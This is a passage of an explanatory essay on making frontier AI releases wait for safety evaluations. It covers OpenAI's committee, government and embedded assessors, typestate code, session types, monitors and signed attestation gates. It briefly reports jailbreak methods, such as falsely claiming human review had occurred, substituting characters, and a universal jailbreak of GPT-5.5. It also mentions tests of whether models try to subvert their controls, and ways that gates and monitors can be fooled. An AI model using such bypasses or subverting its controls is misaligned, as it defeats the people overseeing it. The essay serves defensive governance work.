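OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an even earlier check. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. A type could stop a training program from continuing without the documentation, but specialists would still have to read the argument and decide whether it was convincing.

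### Delays by the safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to hold models back. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". In many other cases, its requests for information or more data before its final review also caused delays. Kolter said there had been no pushback. As Not For Private Gain points out, the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its authority. Both formal requests predate the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, since Kolter testified before OpenAI had released the first Astra model.

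In a pipeline, a formal request for a delay could be a transition to a `Delayed` state, which the model could leave only with the committee's agreement. A request for more data needs no transition, because the model stays in the same state while somebody finds the answer. Its history of states is then the same as if the committee had approved it at once, so a developer that wanted a record of these questions would have to log them.

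The pipeline could also enforce the committee's right to approve a release, if `release` required the committee's consent as an argument. The quality of the review would depend on the members' time and resources. Not For Private Gain notes that they are part-time board members, and that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to supporting their oversight.

The programmer would also need to know which transitions require the committee's consent. The committee's approval right covers the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. They might cover only the move to release, or also staff access and the decision to resume training after an incident.

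## Evaluations run by governments and outside researchers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the organisation whose models it reviews. Government bodies and research groups that test models they did not build have fewer reasons to want those models released. A pipeline could include an outside evaluation as one of its stages, but the compiler would check only the developer's program, not the evaluator's work, which happens on other computers under other people's control.

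### Government tests before release

The main US evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

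These tests can lead to fixes. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work with Anthropic that found people could bypass the safeguards by claiming that human review had already happened or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses.

But developers take part voluntarily, so these evaluations can't be a required state in the pipeline. As with the exemptions in Anthropic's earlier policy, the state graph would need a route to `Released` that skips them.

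Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, adds another voluntary arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners". A model qualifies if it meets a classified threshold for cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets that threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

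If an agency keeps its threshold secret, a programmer can't encode it in a type. The pipeline would have to request the agency's decision on whether a model qualified, and treat that decision as a run-time result.

CAISI's independence is in doubt. SecureWorld reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a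 White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

This means that people outside the government have little information for checking a test result, though it doesn't show that any result was wrong.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The same month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. An embedded assessor works inside the company but for another organisation, and OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire,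 METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

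Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses an unusual amount about the pilot's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can also ask Transluce to redact confidential material from the public report. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on such models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

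Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that, under its terms, it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

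Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

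None of the four assessments is a test that a particular model must pass before release, partly by design. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company uses a model internally. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, because it happened much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

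METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes the same approach. It assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when models are released. A finding about a company has no obvious place in a `Model<S>`. The pipeline's `release` function could take a recent report on the company as an extra argument, but the program would have to check the report's date at run time.

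### External review at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. External reviewers receive a nearly unredacted version and publish their comments on it.

The policy does not require this review to come before a release. Anthropic's experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. Within a week after that, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes the review will be finished before the board and the trust see the report, and may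 require this later.

Even that change would not put the review before a release, because Risk Reports don't accompany new models. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model affects the previous analysis, but outsiders don't have to review that discussion. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and releases such a model on 15 March. The next report might not appear until 1 September, and the reviewers' comments not until October, almost seven months after the release.

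The review is also compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it will work towards such reviews.

The policy is stricter about independence. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on companies like itself.

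In the state graph, this review would be a transition out of `Released`, and a program can leave a model in that state without the review.

### A message from outside the program

Suppose a developer did make an outside evaluation compulsory. In the Rust pipeline, it would be a function that waits for a message:

```rust
use std::sync::mpsc::Receiver;

pub struct Evaluated;
pub enum Verdict { Pass, Fail }

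impl Model<Safeguarded> {
    pub fn outside_evaluation(
        self,
        inbox: &Receiver<Verdict>,
    ) -> Outcome<Evaluated> {
        match inbox.recv() {   // waits for a message
            Ok(Verdict::Pass) => Outcome::Passed(self.relabel()),
            _ => Outcome::Failed(self.relabel()),
        }
    }
}
```

If `approve` exists only for a `Model<Evaluated>`, the compiler rejects any program that skips this function. For brevity, the code treats a lost connection as a failure.

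As with the empty safeguard test, no one can tell from the type what work, if any, produced the result. An engineer at the developer could even write `outbox.send(Verdict::Pass)` without involving the evaluator.

A more detailed message would help a little. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A developer could build such facts into the type:

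```rust
pub struct OutsideReport {
    pub verdict: Verdict,
    pub days_of_access: u32,
    pub requests_refused: u32,
    pub redacted: bool,
}
```

A Rust program can't create this value with a field missing, so an evaluator couldn't give a verdict without also stating how long it had worked and how often the developer had refused its requests. The pipeline could then reject any report based on less than, say, 30 days of access. But somebody still has to enter the true numbers, and `redacted: true` doesn't show what the redaction removed.

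A required message also does not guarantee that anyone acts on its contents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A pipeline that stops on `Fail` gives the verdict some influence, but the developer's engineers can edit the line of code that stops it.

### The tested version and the released version

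NIST says that developers frequently give models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. This stops refusals from hiding what a model can do, but the model CAISI tests then differs by design from the one the public gets.

Evaluations also differ in timing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but the developer may keep training the model after they finish. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to its answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

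Final candidates may reach outside evaluators late. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1. METR thought more effort would probably have drawn out higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

The names in the `evidence` module would handle this badly. If the version without safeguards has its own name, the compiler rejects its report as evidence for the released version. If both versions share a name, the compiler lets a test of one stand in for any test of the other. A better design keeps one name but gives the two kinds of report different types:

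```rust
impl<'id> Named<'id> {
    pub fn release(
        self,
        abilities: AbilityReport<'id>,     // safeguards removed
        safeguards: SafeguardReport<'id>,  // as users will get it
    ) { /* ... */ }
}
```

A program can no longer release a model based on an ability test alone. However, engineers have to make the version without safeguards, and the function that gives that version the released model's name would compile even if they had started from the wrong checkpoint.

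A case from April 2026 shows why the second report matters. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified, but the institute could not properly test that version.

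Typestate could have represented this problem. Changing the safeguards would reset a safeguard flag to pending, as `reopen_autonomy` does for the autonomy flag. If any tester could set the flag to done, OpenAI's own tests would have been enough. If the institute's test had a separate flag, the program could not have reached release without another message from the institute. The developer would have had to choose this stricter rule in advance, and no law or agreement appears to have required it.

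Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argues that without such a check, the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe. He acknowledges that the updated safeguards may well be sound and that OpenAI has other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning accounts.

### A protocol for three programs

The pipeline treats the evaluator as a source of messages because typestate describes one object in one program. Multiparty session types, a method from type theory, describe the whole exchange of messages between several programs. Kohei Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced them in 2008.

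A programmer writes a global type, which lists every message in the conversation with its sender, its receiver and its place in the order. A tool then works out each party's part from the global type. The compiler checks each program against its part, much as it checks the use of a file against the states `Open` and `Closed`.

Here is a global type for a release, in schematic form. The release service is the program that makes the model public:

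```
developer -> evaluator : Submit(Model)
developer -> service   : Stage(Model)
evaluator -> service   : Pass or Fail
service   -> developer : Notice(Text)
```

The tool would derive these three parts:

```
developer:  send Submit to evaluator
            send Stage to service
            receive Notice from service

evaluator:  receive Submit from developer
            send Pass or Fail to service

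service:    receive Stage from developer
            receive Pass or Fail from evaluator
            send Notice to developer
```

The conversation starts when the developer submits the model for testing and stages a copy with the service, which stores it without publishing it. If the developer's program waited for the notice before staging the model, the service would be waiting for the model while the developer waited for the notice, and neither could continue. The compiler prevents this by rejecting the program because it doesn't match the developer's part of the conversation.

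Next, the evaluator tests the model and chooses between `Pass` and `Fail`. Only the evaluator can make this choice, but the service must handle both, so a service with no code for `Fail` would not compile. The verdict goes straight to the service, so the developer's program cannot change it on the way. Inside the service, ordinary typestate can ensure that the function for publishing the model is available only after a `Pass`. Finally, the service notifies the developer of the result.

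The method can also find faults in the protocol itself. Suppose the developer had to send release notes to the service after a `Pass` but not after a `Fail`, but nobody told the developer which verdict the evaluator had given. The tool could not work out a part for the developer, and would reject the global type before anyone wrote a program.

If all three programs match their parts, no program receives a message it isn't prepared for, and the messages follow the global type. Within a single conversation, the programs also can't get stuck waiting for each other in a circle. This improves on the Rust function, which would accept a verdict that arrived before the evaluator had received the model.

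The protocol still doesn't guarantee that the service publishes the model the evaluator tested. `Submit` and `Stage` both carry a value of type `Model`, but the protocol doesn't require the two values to be the same. The evaluator could instead pass the model to the service with its verdict, so that the service could publish only the tested file. But the developer would then have to trust the evaluator with a complete copy of the weights. And if the developer had removed the safeguards for the test, the service would release the model without them.

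### An evaluator who never answers

In a session-typed language with linear values, the evaluator's program can't discard its connection or finish normally without sending a verdict. Rust's affine values would allow both. But even the linear program might wait forever for a person to type in the result, or the evaluator's computer might crash. The basic form of session type theory assumes that every program keeps running and every message arrives.

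If no verdict comes, the service waits and the model stays unpublished. That is safe, but the developer is likely to want a deadline, and a deadline doesn't fit easily into the protocol. In a basic session type, only one party makes each choice. Here the evaluator chooses the verdict, but the service would choose whether to give up waiting. If the evaluator sent `Pass` just as the service gave up, the evaluator's program would treat the conversation as ending in a pass, while the service would treat it as ending in a timeout.

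One remedy is to put a small program between them, on the service's side. This inbox program accepts whatever the evaluator sends and makes the choice itself:

```rust
let verdict = match mail.recv_timeout(limit) {
    Ok(verdict) => verdict,
    Err(_) => Verdict::NoAnswer,   // a third kind of verdict
};
```

The developer, the inbox and the service can now complete the protocol regardless of what the evaluator does. The drawback is that the evaluator is no longer part of it. In practice, the inbox would probably store the deadline as a date and check it once a day, since few programs run without interruption for a month.

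Somebody must decide what `NoAnswer` means. If it blocks the release, an evaluator can stop the model by not responding, perhaps only because the evaluator is short of staff. If it allows the release, the developer benefits from the evaluator's delays and could cause them by supplying the model late or refusing requests for access. The service could also refer the matter to a named person, and the type checker would accept any of these three rules.

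Under existing arrangements, a release mostly does not have to wait for an outside evaluator's response. Executive Order 14409 limits the government's access to 30 days and does not appear to make a release wait for an answer. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days, but their silence would not delay a model either. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, face pressure to delay publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

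### Monitors for unchecked programs

The guarantees of session types depend on every party following the protocol. The service can safely prepare for only `Pass` and `Fail` because the protocol allows the evaluator to send nothing else. If nobody has checked the evaluator's program, it might send two verdicts for one model. The second could then wait in the service's queue until the next model arrived, and the service would treat it as the verdict on that model.

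A government agency is unlikely to write its evaluation software to suit a developer's protocol, especially if the work is classified. Even if it did, the developer couldn't be sure the agency was running the program the compiler had checked. The agency would have the same doubt about the developer's release service.

Run-time monitors are a partial answer. *Correctly Communicating Software* (2024) deals with networks of "blackboxes", programs whose inner workings nobody else can inspect. It uses the global type both to specify the protocol and to generate a monitor for each blackbox. In outline, the monitor sits between the program and the network and tracks which step the program has reached in its part of the protocol. If a message fits that step, the monitor passes it on and moves to the next one. Otherwise it reports a violation.

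For the release protocol, a monitor on the evaluator would have these effects:

| What the evaluator does | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Sends `Pass` before it has received a model | Reports a violation |
| Sends a second verdict on the same model | Reports a violation |
| Sends a message other than `Pass` or `Fail` | Reports a violation |
| Never answers | Nothing, unless it has a deadline |
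| Sends `Pass` without running a test | Passes the message on |
| Tests a version that differs from the staged one | Passes the message on |

The fourth row holds because a monitor checks only the messages sent so far. However long the evaluator has been silent, a verdict could still arrive, so the monitor can't treat the silence as a violation without a clock.

A monitor finds faults only at run time. This matters less for a release, because a monitor can block a premature `Pass` before the service publishes anything.

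Whoever runs the monitor can change it or switch it off. If it runs on the developer's computers, it protects the developer from a faulty evaluator, but does little to assure the evaluator that the service will act on a `Fail`. The evaluator would also need a monitor on the service, running somewhere the developer doesn't control. A monitor that reads only a message's type can't distinguish a `Pass` sent by CAISI from one that an engineer at the developer sent in CAISI's name, so the message would need a signature.

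## Signed evaluation records checked at deployment

A value of type `Model<Approved>` exists only while the program that created it is running. When that program saves the checkpoint to disk, the file holds the weights but not the type. A second program that loads the file has to read the checkpoint's state from a separate record. That record is ordinary data, and Rust's type rules don't control who writes it.

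### Labels in a model registry

Many companies keep such records in a model registry, a database of trained models and their versions. In MLflow, an open-source registry, a version can be in a stage such as Staging or Production. *Migrate workflows and models to Unity Catalog* describes Databricks' older registry, where a person had to approve each request to move a version between stages, much as reviewers approve a model in the Rust pipeline. But several versions could be in Production at once, and a program that requested the Production model got the latest of them.

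Stages are now on their way out. A warning in MLflow's code announces that a future major release will remove them, and Databricks has replaced them with aliases, tags and deployment jobs. An alias here is a movable name, such as `champion`, that points to one version. A tag is a label with a value. This line, from MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, marks version 1 of a model as approved:

```python
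client.set_model_version_tag("example-model", "1", "validation_status", "approved")
```

The line doesn't run a test or look up a result. Moving an alias is just as easy. If somebody points `champion` at a new version, a serving program that loads `champion` will load that version the next time it runs, with no change to its code.

A deployment job runs whenever somebody adds a new version of a model. Databricks's template for this job has three tasks: evaluation, an approval check and deployment. The approval check reads one of the version's tags and stops the job unless its value is "approved". This makes it a deployment gate, a run-time check that refuses to serve a model unless the required evidence is present. It would stop the release if an engineer forgot to ask for approval. But anyone with permission to apply tags can type "approved", and the tag describes a database entry, so it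 would stay the same if somebody replaced the weights file behind that entry.

### Hashes and signatures

A stronger record identifies both the file and the person vouching for it. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, identifies the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. A digital signature identifies the evaluator, who signs a text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the text came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since it was signed.

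Together they support a gate that works like this:

1. The developer finishes a checkpoint and sends it to the evaluators.
2. Each evaluator hashes the checkpoint, tests it, and signs a statement that gives the hash, the kind of test and the result.
3. The developer stores the statements alongside the weights. Anyone who edits a statement invalidates its signature.
4. Just before loading a checkpoint, the serving system hashes it again. It looks for a statement of every required kind, from the right signer, with the same hash and a passing result.
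5. If any statement is missing, the system refuses to serve the model.

A signed statement of this kind is an attestation. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the general form as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where the property could be a benchmark score. The coalition wants a model's users to decide which signers they trust. If a signer makes a false claim, users can trust that signer less in future.

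A large model consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The coalition therefore recommends hashing the files separately, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest once. It also recommends signing the model both when training ends and when the company publishes it, since an insider could alter the model in between.

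*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for these signatures. NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't cover evaluations. The format reserves a section for additional fields, which Maruseac and colleagues listed as future work.

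### Steps, signers and files in in-toto

A gate also needs a trustworthy list of the statements it should require. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) designed *in-toto*, a framework that provides such a list for ordinary software. Attackers had often tampered with software between the writing, building and packaging steps.

The project's owner writes and signs a file called the layout. For each step, the layout specifies whose keys may sign, how many signatures are needed, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs a record called a link, which contains the command, the hashes of the input files (materials) and output files (products), and other results such as error messages.

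Rules in the layout connect the steps. In the paper's example, the `tag` step produces the source file `foo.c`, and the `build` step compiles it. The layout's rule for `build` is `MATCH foo.c WITH PRODUCTS FROM tag`. The verifying program compares the hash of `foo.c` in the two links. If the builder used a different file, even a genuine earlier version of `foo.c`, the hashes differ and verification fails.

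Before it applies these rules, the program checks the owner's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date. It then discards any link without a valid signature from a permitted key, and checks whether each step has enough links left.

A layout for a model release could look like this, in schematic form:

```
train        signed by: training team
             CREATE weights

capability   signed by: outside evaluator
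             MATCH weights WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
             CREATE capability-report

safeguards   signed by: safeguards team
             MATCH weights WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
             CREATE safeguards-report

approve      signed by: any two of three named reviewers
             MATCH weights WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
             MATCH capability-report WITH PRODUCTS FROM capability
             MATCH safeguards-report WITH PRODUCTS FROM safeguards
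```

The `approve` step fixes a weakness in the Rust pipeline, where one engineer could write both approval calls. Here the gate requires signatures from two different keys, and the company can give each key to a different person.

The order of the steps depends on which files each step uses. The reviewers' links must contain the hashes of both reports, so the reviewers can't have signed before the reports existed. But this layout allows the capability and safeguard tests in either order, because neither uses the other's report. A policy that puts capability tests first would need the capability report among the materials of the `safeguards` step.

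Torres-Arias and colleagues examined whether three real deployments of in-toto would have stopped 30 attacks on software suppliers between 2010 and 2019. All three would have stopped the 23 attacks in which nobody stole a signing key. The other seven involved, or may have involved, stolen keys. The deployment that never required more than one signature per step would have stopped 25 of the 30 attacks, and the two that required several signatures for a critical step would have stopped 27 and 30. These figures come from the designers' own analysis of past attacks, so they don't show how attackers would adapt.

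Verification added less than 0.6 seconds to the installation of one company's software. A frontier model would take longer to verify because it is much larger. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes a little over eight minutes, though a system can hash several files at once.

### A statement about an older checkpoint

Suppose an outside evaluator runs capability tests on checkpoint-0412, which passes. The safeguards team then finds a way round the model's refusals, so the developer trains the model further and produces checkpoint-0419. The team tests the new checkpoint, the reviewers approve it, and an engineer collects the three required statements.

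in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a format in which each statement identifies its subject by hash. In shortened form, the evaluator's statement reads:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "checkpoint-0412",
    "digest": { "sha256": "3b7e..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "capability-tests",
  "predicate": { "result": "PASSED" }
}
```

The serving system hashes the checkpoint it is about to load, checkpoint-0419, and gets `c41d...`. It then goes through the statements:

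| Statement | Signature | Hash in the statement | Result | Counts towards release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Valid | `3b7e...` | Passed | No |
| Safeguard tests | Valid | `c41d...` | Passed | Yes |
| Release decision | Valid | `c41d...` | Approved | Yes |

The gate blocks the model, although all three signatures are genuine and all three results are favourable. Renaming the new file "checkpoint-0412" would make no difference, because the gate compares hashes, not filenames. A gate that checked only for an "approved" tag would have let the model through once somebody applied the tag.

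The developer can now send checkpoint-0419 to the evaluator for new tests. If the policy allows it, the evaluator could instead sign a statement that the earlier results still apply. That requires a judgement about how much the model has changed, like the one in Anthropic's exemption for models that are not "notably more capable". The hash doesn't measure the size of the change, since a month of further training and a harmless change of file format both produce a new hash.

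The evaluator's statement could also contain more detail. The test-result format from in-toto has fields for the test's configuration and for lists of the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. A gate could use these fields to apply its own pass mark.

### Evaluations inside attested hardware

The gate relies on the evaluator's word that the tests took place. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of that trust with hardware. The tests run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The hardware signs a record of the software loaded into the environment, using a key that can't be extracted.

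After the developer and the auditor check that record, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor the encrypted test code and questions. The environment runs the tests and publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The auditor never gets a readable copy of the weights. The developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them.

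The finished model also runs in a trusted environment, which compares the model's hash with the one in the audit record and stops if they differ. Users can get an attestation with each answer, showing that the answer came from the audited model.

This design can expose an empty test like the earlier version of `safeguards_hold`, which passed every model. If the auditor and a regulator have agreed on the test code in advance, an empty function's hash will differ from that of the agreed code. But the method only works for tests that run as programs. The British experts who spent six hours looking for a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 were improvising, so nobody could have agreed on a hash of their work beforehand.

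The prototype is slow and ran only a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is far below the frontier. The model was compressed and ran without a graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without the protected environment and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. However, the protected GPUs they considered could not share one model, and frontier models are usually too big for a single GPU.

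A further problem is that the protocol allows a developer to test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full model 58.9%, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in at once. A gap in that direction on a dangerous-capability test would be a safety problem, because the public would get a more capable model than the one that passed.

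Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which for the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers so that each user can choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

### Evidence that only a signature check can create

A gate is useless if the serving program never calls it, and typestate can prevent that mistake. In this module, `release` requires a value that only a successful signature check can create:

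```rust
pub mod gate {
    struct Rule { kind: &'static str, signer: PublicKey }

    // The policy: which statements to require, and from whom.
    fn required() -> Vec<Rule> { todo!() }

    // The field is private, so only `check` can create this.
    pub struct Evidence { weights: Vec<u8> }

    pub fn check(
        weights: Vec<u8>,
        statements: &[Statement],
    ) -> Result<Evidence, &'static str> {
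        let hash = sha256(&weights);
        for rule in required() {
            let met = statements.iter().any(|s| {
                s.signed_by(&rule.signer)
                    && s.kind == rule.kind
                    && s.hash == hash
                    && s.passed
            });
            if !met { return Err(rule.kind); }   // names what is missing
        }
        Ok(Evidence { weights })
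    }

    pub fn release(evidence: Evidence) { /* ...serve the weights... */ }
}
```

`Statement`, `PublicKey` and `sha256` stand for parts of a cryptography library. If a programmer leaves out the call to `check`, there is no `Evidence` to give to `release`, and the program does not compile. Whether `check` succeeds depends on the files it receives at run time. For checkpoint-0419, `check` would return an error naming the capability tests.

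`Evidence` contains the same bytes that `check` hashed, so swapping the file on disk between the check and the release doesn't change what is released. For a model too large for one machine's memory, each machine could check its own files against a signed manifest.

The module itself defines the list of required statements. If the list were an argument to `check`, a caller could pass an empty one and get evidence for any model, much as callers of Otto's `ValidatedDreson` could supply their own exceptions. The module could instead read the list from a layout signed by the safety staff, who could then change the policy without recompiling the program.

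The names in the `evidence` module tied a report to a model only within one run. Here, a program that starts weeks after the tests can create a new typed value from the weights and the signed statements. The design also lets a regulator give consent that the developer can't forge, because the module contains the regulator's public key and the regulator keeps the private one.

### Signed admission in SAGE

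In *SAGE*, published in July, Eslamimehr (2026) specifies a similar gate within a larger set of controls on generative AI. Each release candidate has a signed manifest whose hash covers the model and its prompt, tools and routing. This coverage matters because the same weights can do more harm with more powerful tools.

The candidate is eligible for release at time t only if every part of this condition holds:

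```
valid signature  AND  t < expiry date  AND  no blocking findings
AND  access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval attested
AND  measured risk ≤ limit, in each of six risk domains
```

The evaluation domains include cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical and biological risks. Separate security and safety approvers sign the manifest. If any check fails, the candidate model stays offline. A material change to a released model revokes its admission until the changed model has been evaluated and signed again. The expiry date gives the gate a time limit, which typestate can't express.

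Eslamimehr proves that lowering a risk limit, adding a blocking finding or letting a manifest expire can't make an ineligible manifest eligible. This is because the parts of the eligibility condition are joined by AND, and each of these changes can only make a part false. The theorem doesn't cover raising a limit, which could make a risky model eligible. SAGE's automatic controller isn't allowed to change the limits, but the people who sign a new manifest can.

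A model checker, a tool that explores every state a system can reach, confirmed that in a simplified version of the design, a release goes live only when all prerequisites hold. Like the theorem about the Rust pipeline, this result concerns a state graph. Eslamimehr did not deploy the signing and review services, and describes them as "specified interfaces, not deployment claims". The paper's experiment sent 840 requests to ten commercial models to see how they handled harmful and harmless prompts, so it provides no evidence about how well the gate would work.

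### Compile-time and run-time checks compared

| | Typestate | Signed records and a gate |
|---|---|---|
| When a missing evaluation comes to light | When the program compiles | When the system tries to load the model |
| Which copies the check covers | Values inside one program | Any copy loaded by a system that runs the gate |
| Whom the developer must trust | The compiler's developers and anyone who can edit the release module | The signers, whoever sets the list of required statements, and whoever runs the serving system |

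Refusing a release is safe, but the gate may do so on launch day, when new tests would take weeks. The compiler can find a missing step before the first test begins but can't detect that a step in an earlier run used the wrong checkpoint, as in the example, so the two methods catch different mistakes. A developer could also look for problems before launch day by running the gate every time a new statement arrives.

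The gate covers more copies of the model than typestate does, but only where somebody has installed it. A partner or thief who loads the weights into their own software can leave the gate out. SAGE excludes theft of the weights from the threats it addresses. But a cooperative partner can check the signed statements for itself, which it couldn't do with the developer's types. Attested hardware might extend the gate to less cooperative partners. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer sends its weights only to an environment whose software it has checked, so the developer could require that software to include the gate.

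A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the text. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe a "fake-check", in which an attacker who has stolen a tester's key signs a passing result for tests that failed. A dishonest tester could do the same with their own key. An honest result may also come from a weak test. The Coalition for Secure AI cautions that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

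The gate also can't detect a statement that the developer leaves out. Suppose a developer commissions the same test from five evaluators whose keys the policy accepts, and the model fails four times. The developer can submit the one passing statement, and a gate that needs only one will accept it. Schnabl and colleagues publish audit results to a public log. Such a log would reveal the four failures if every evaluator had to record its result there, whatever the outcome.

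## Laws and bills that set an order for release

A deployment gate checks signed statements against a list. In the designs so far, the developer draws up that list, but a law could set it instead. Several laws and bills already put certain steps before a release, so a programmer can draw each law or bill as a state graph. Unlike in the Rust pipeline, an official, a court or the passing of a set date can also move a model from one state to another.

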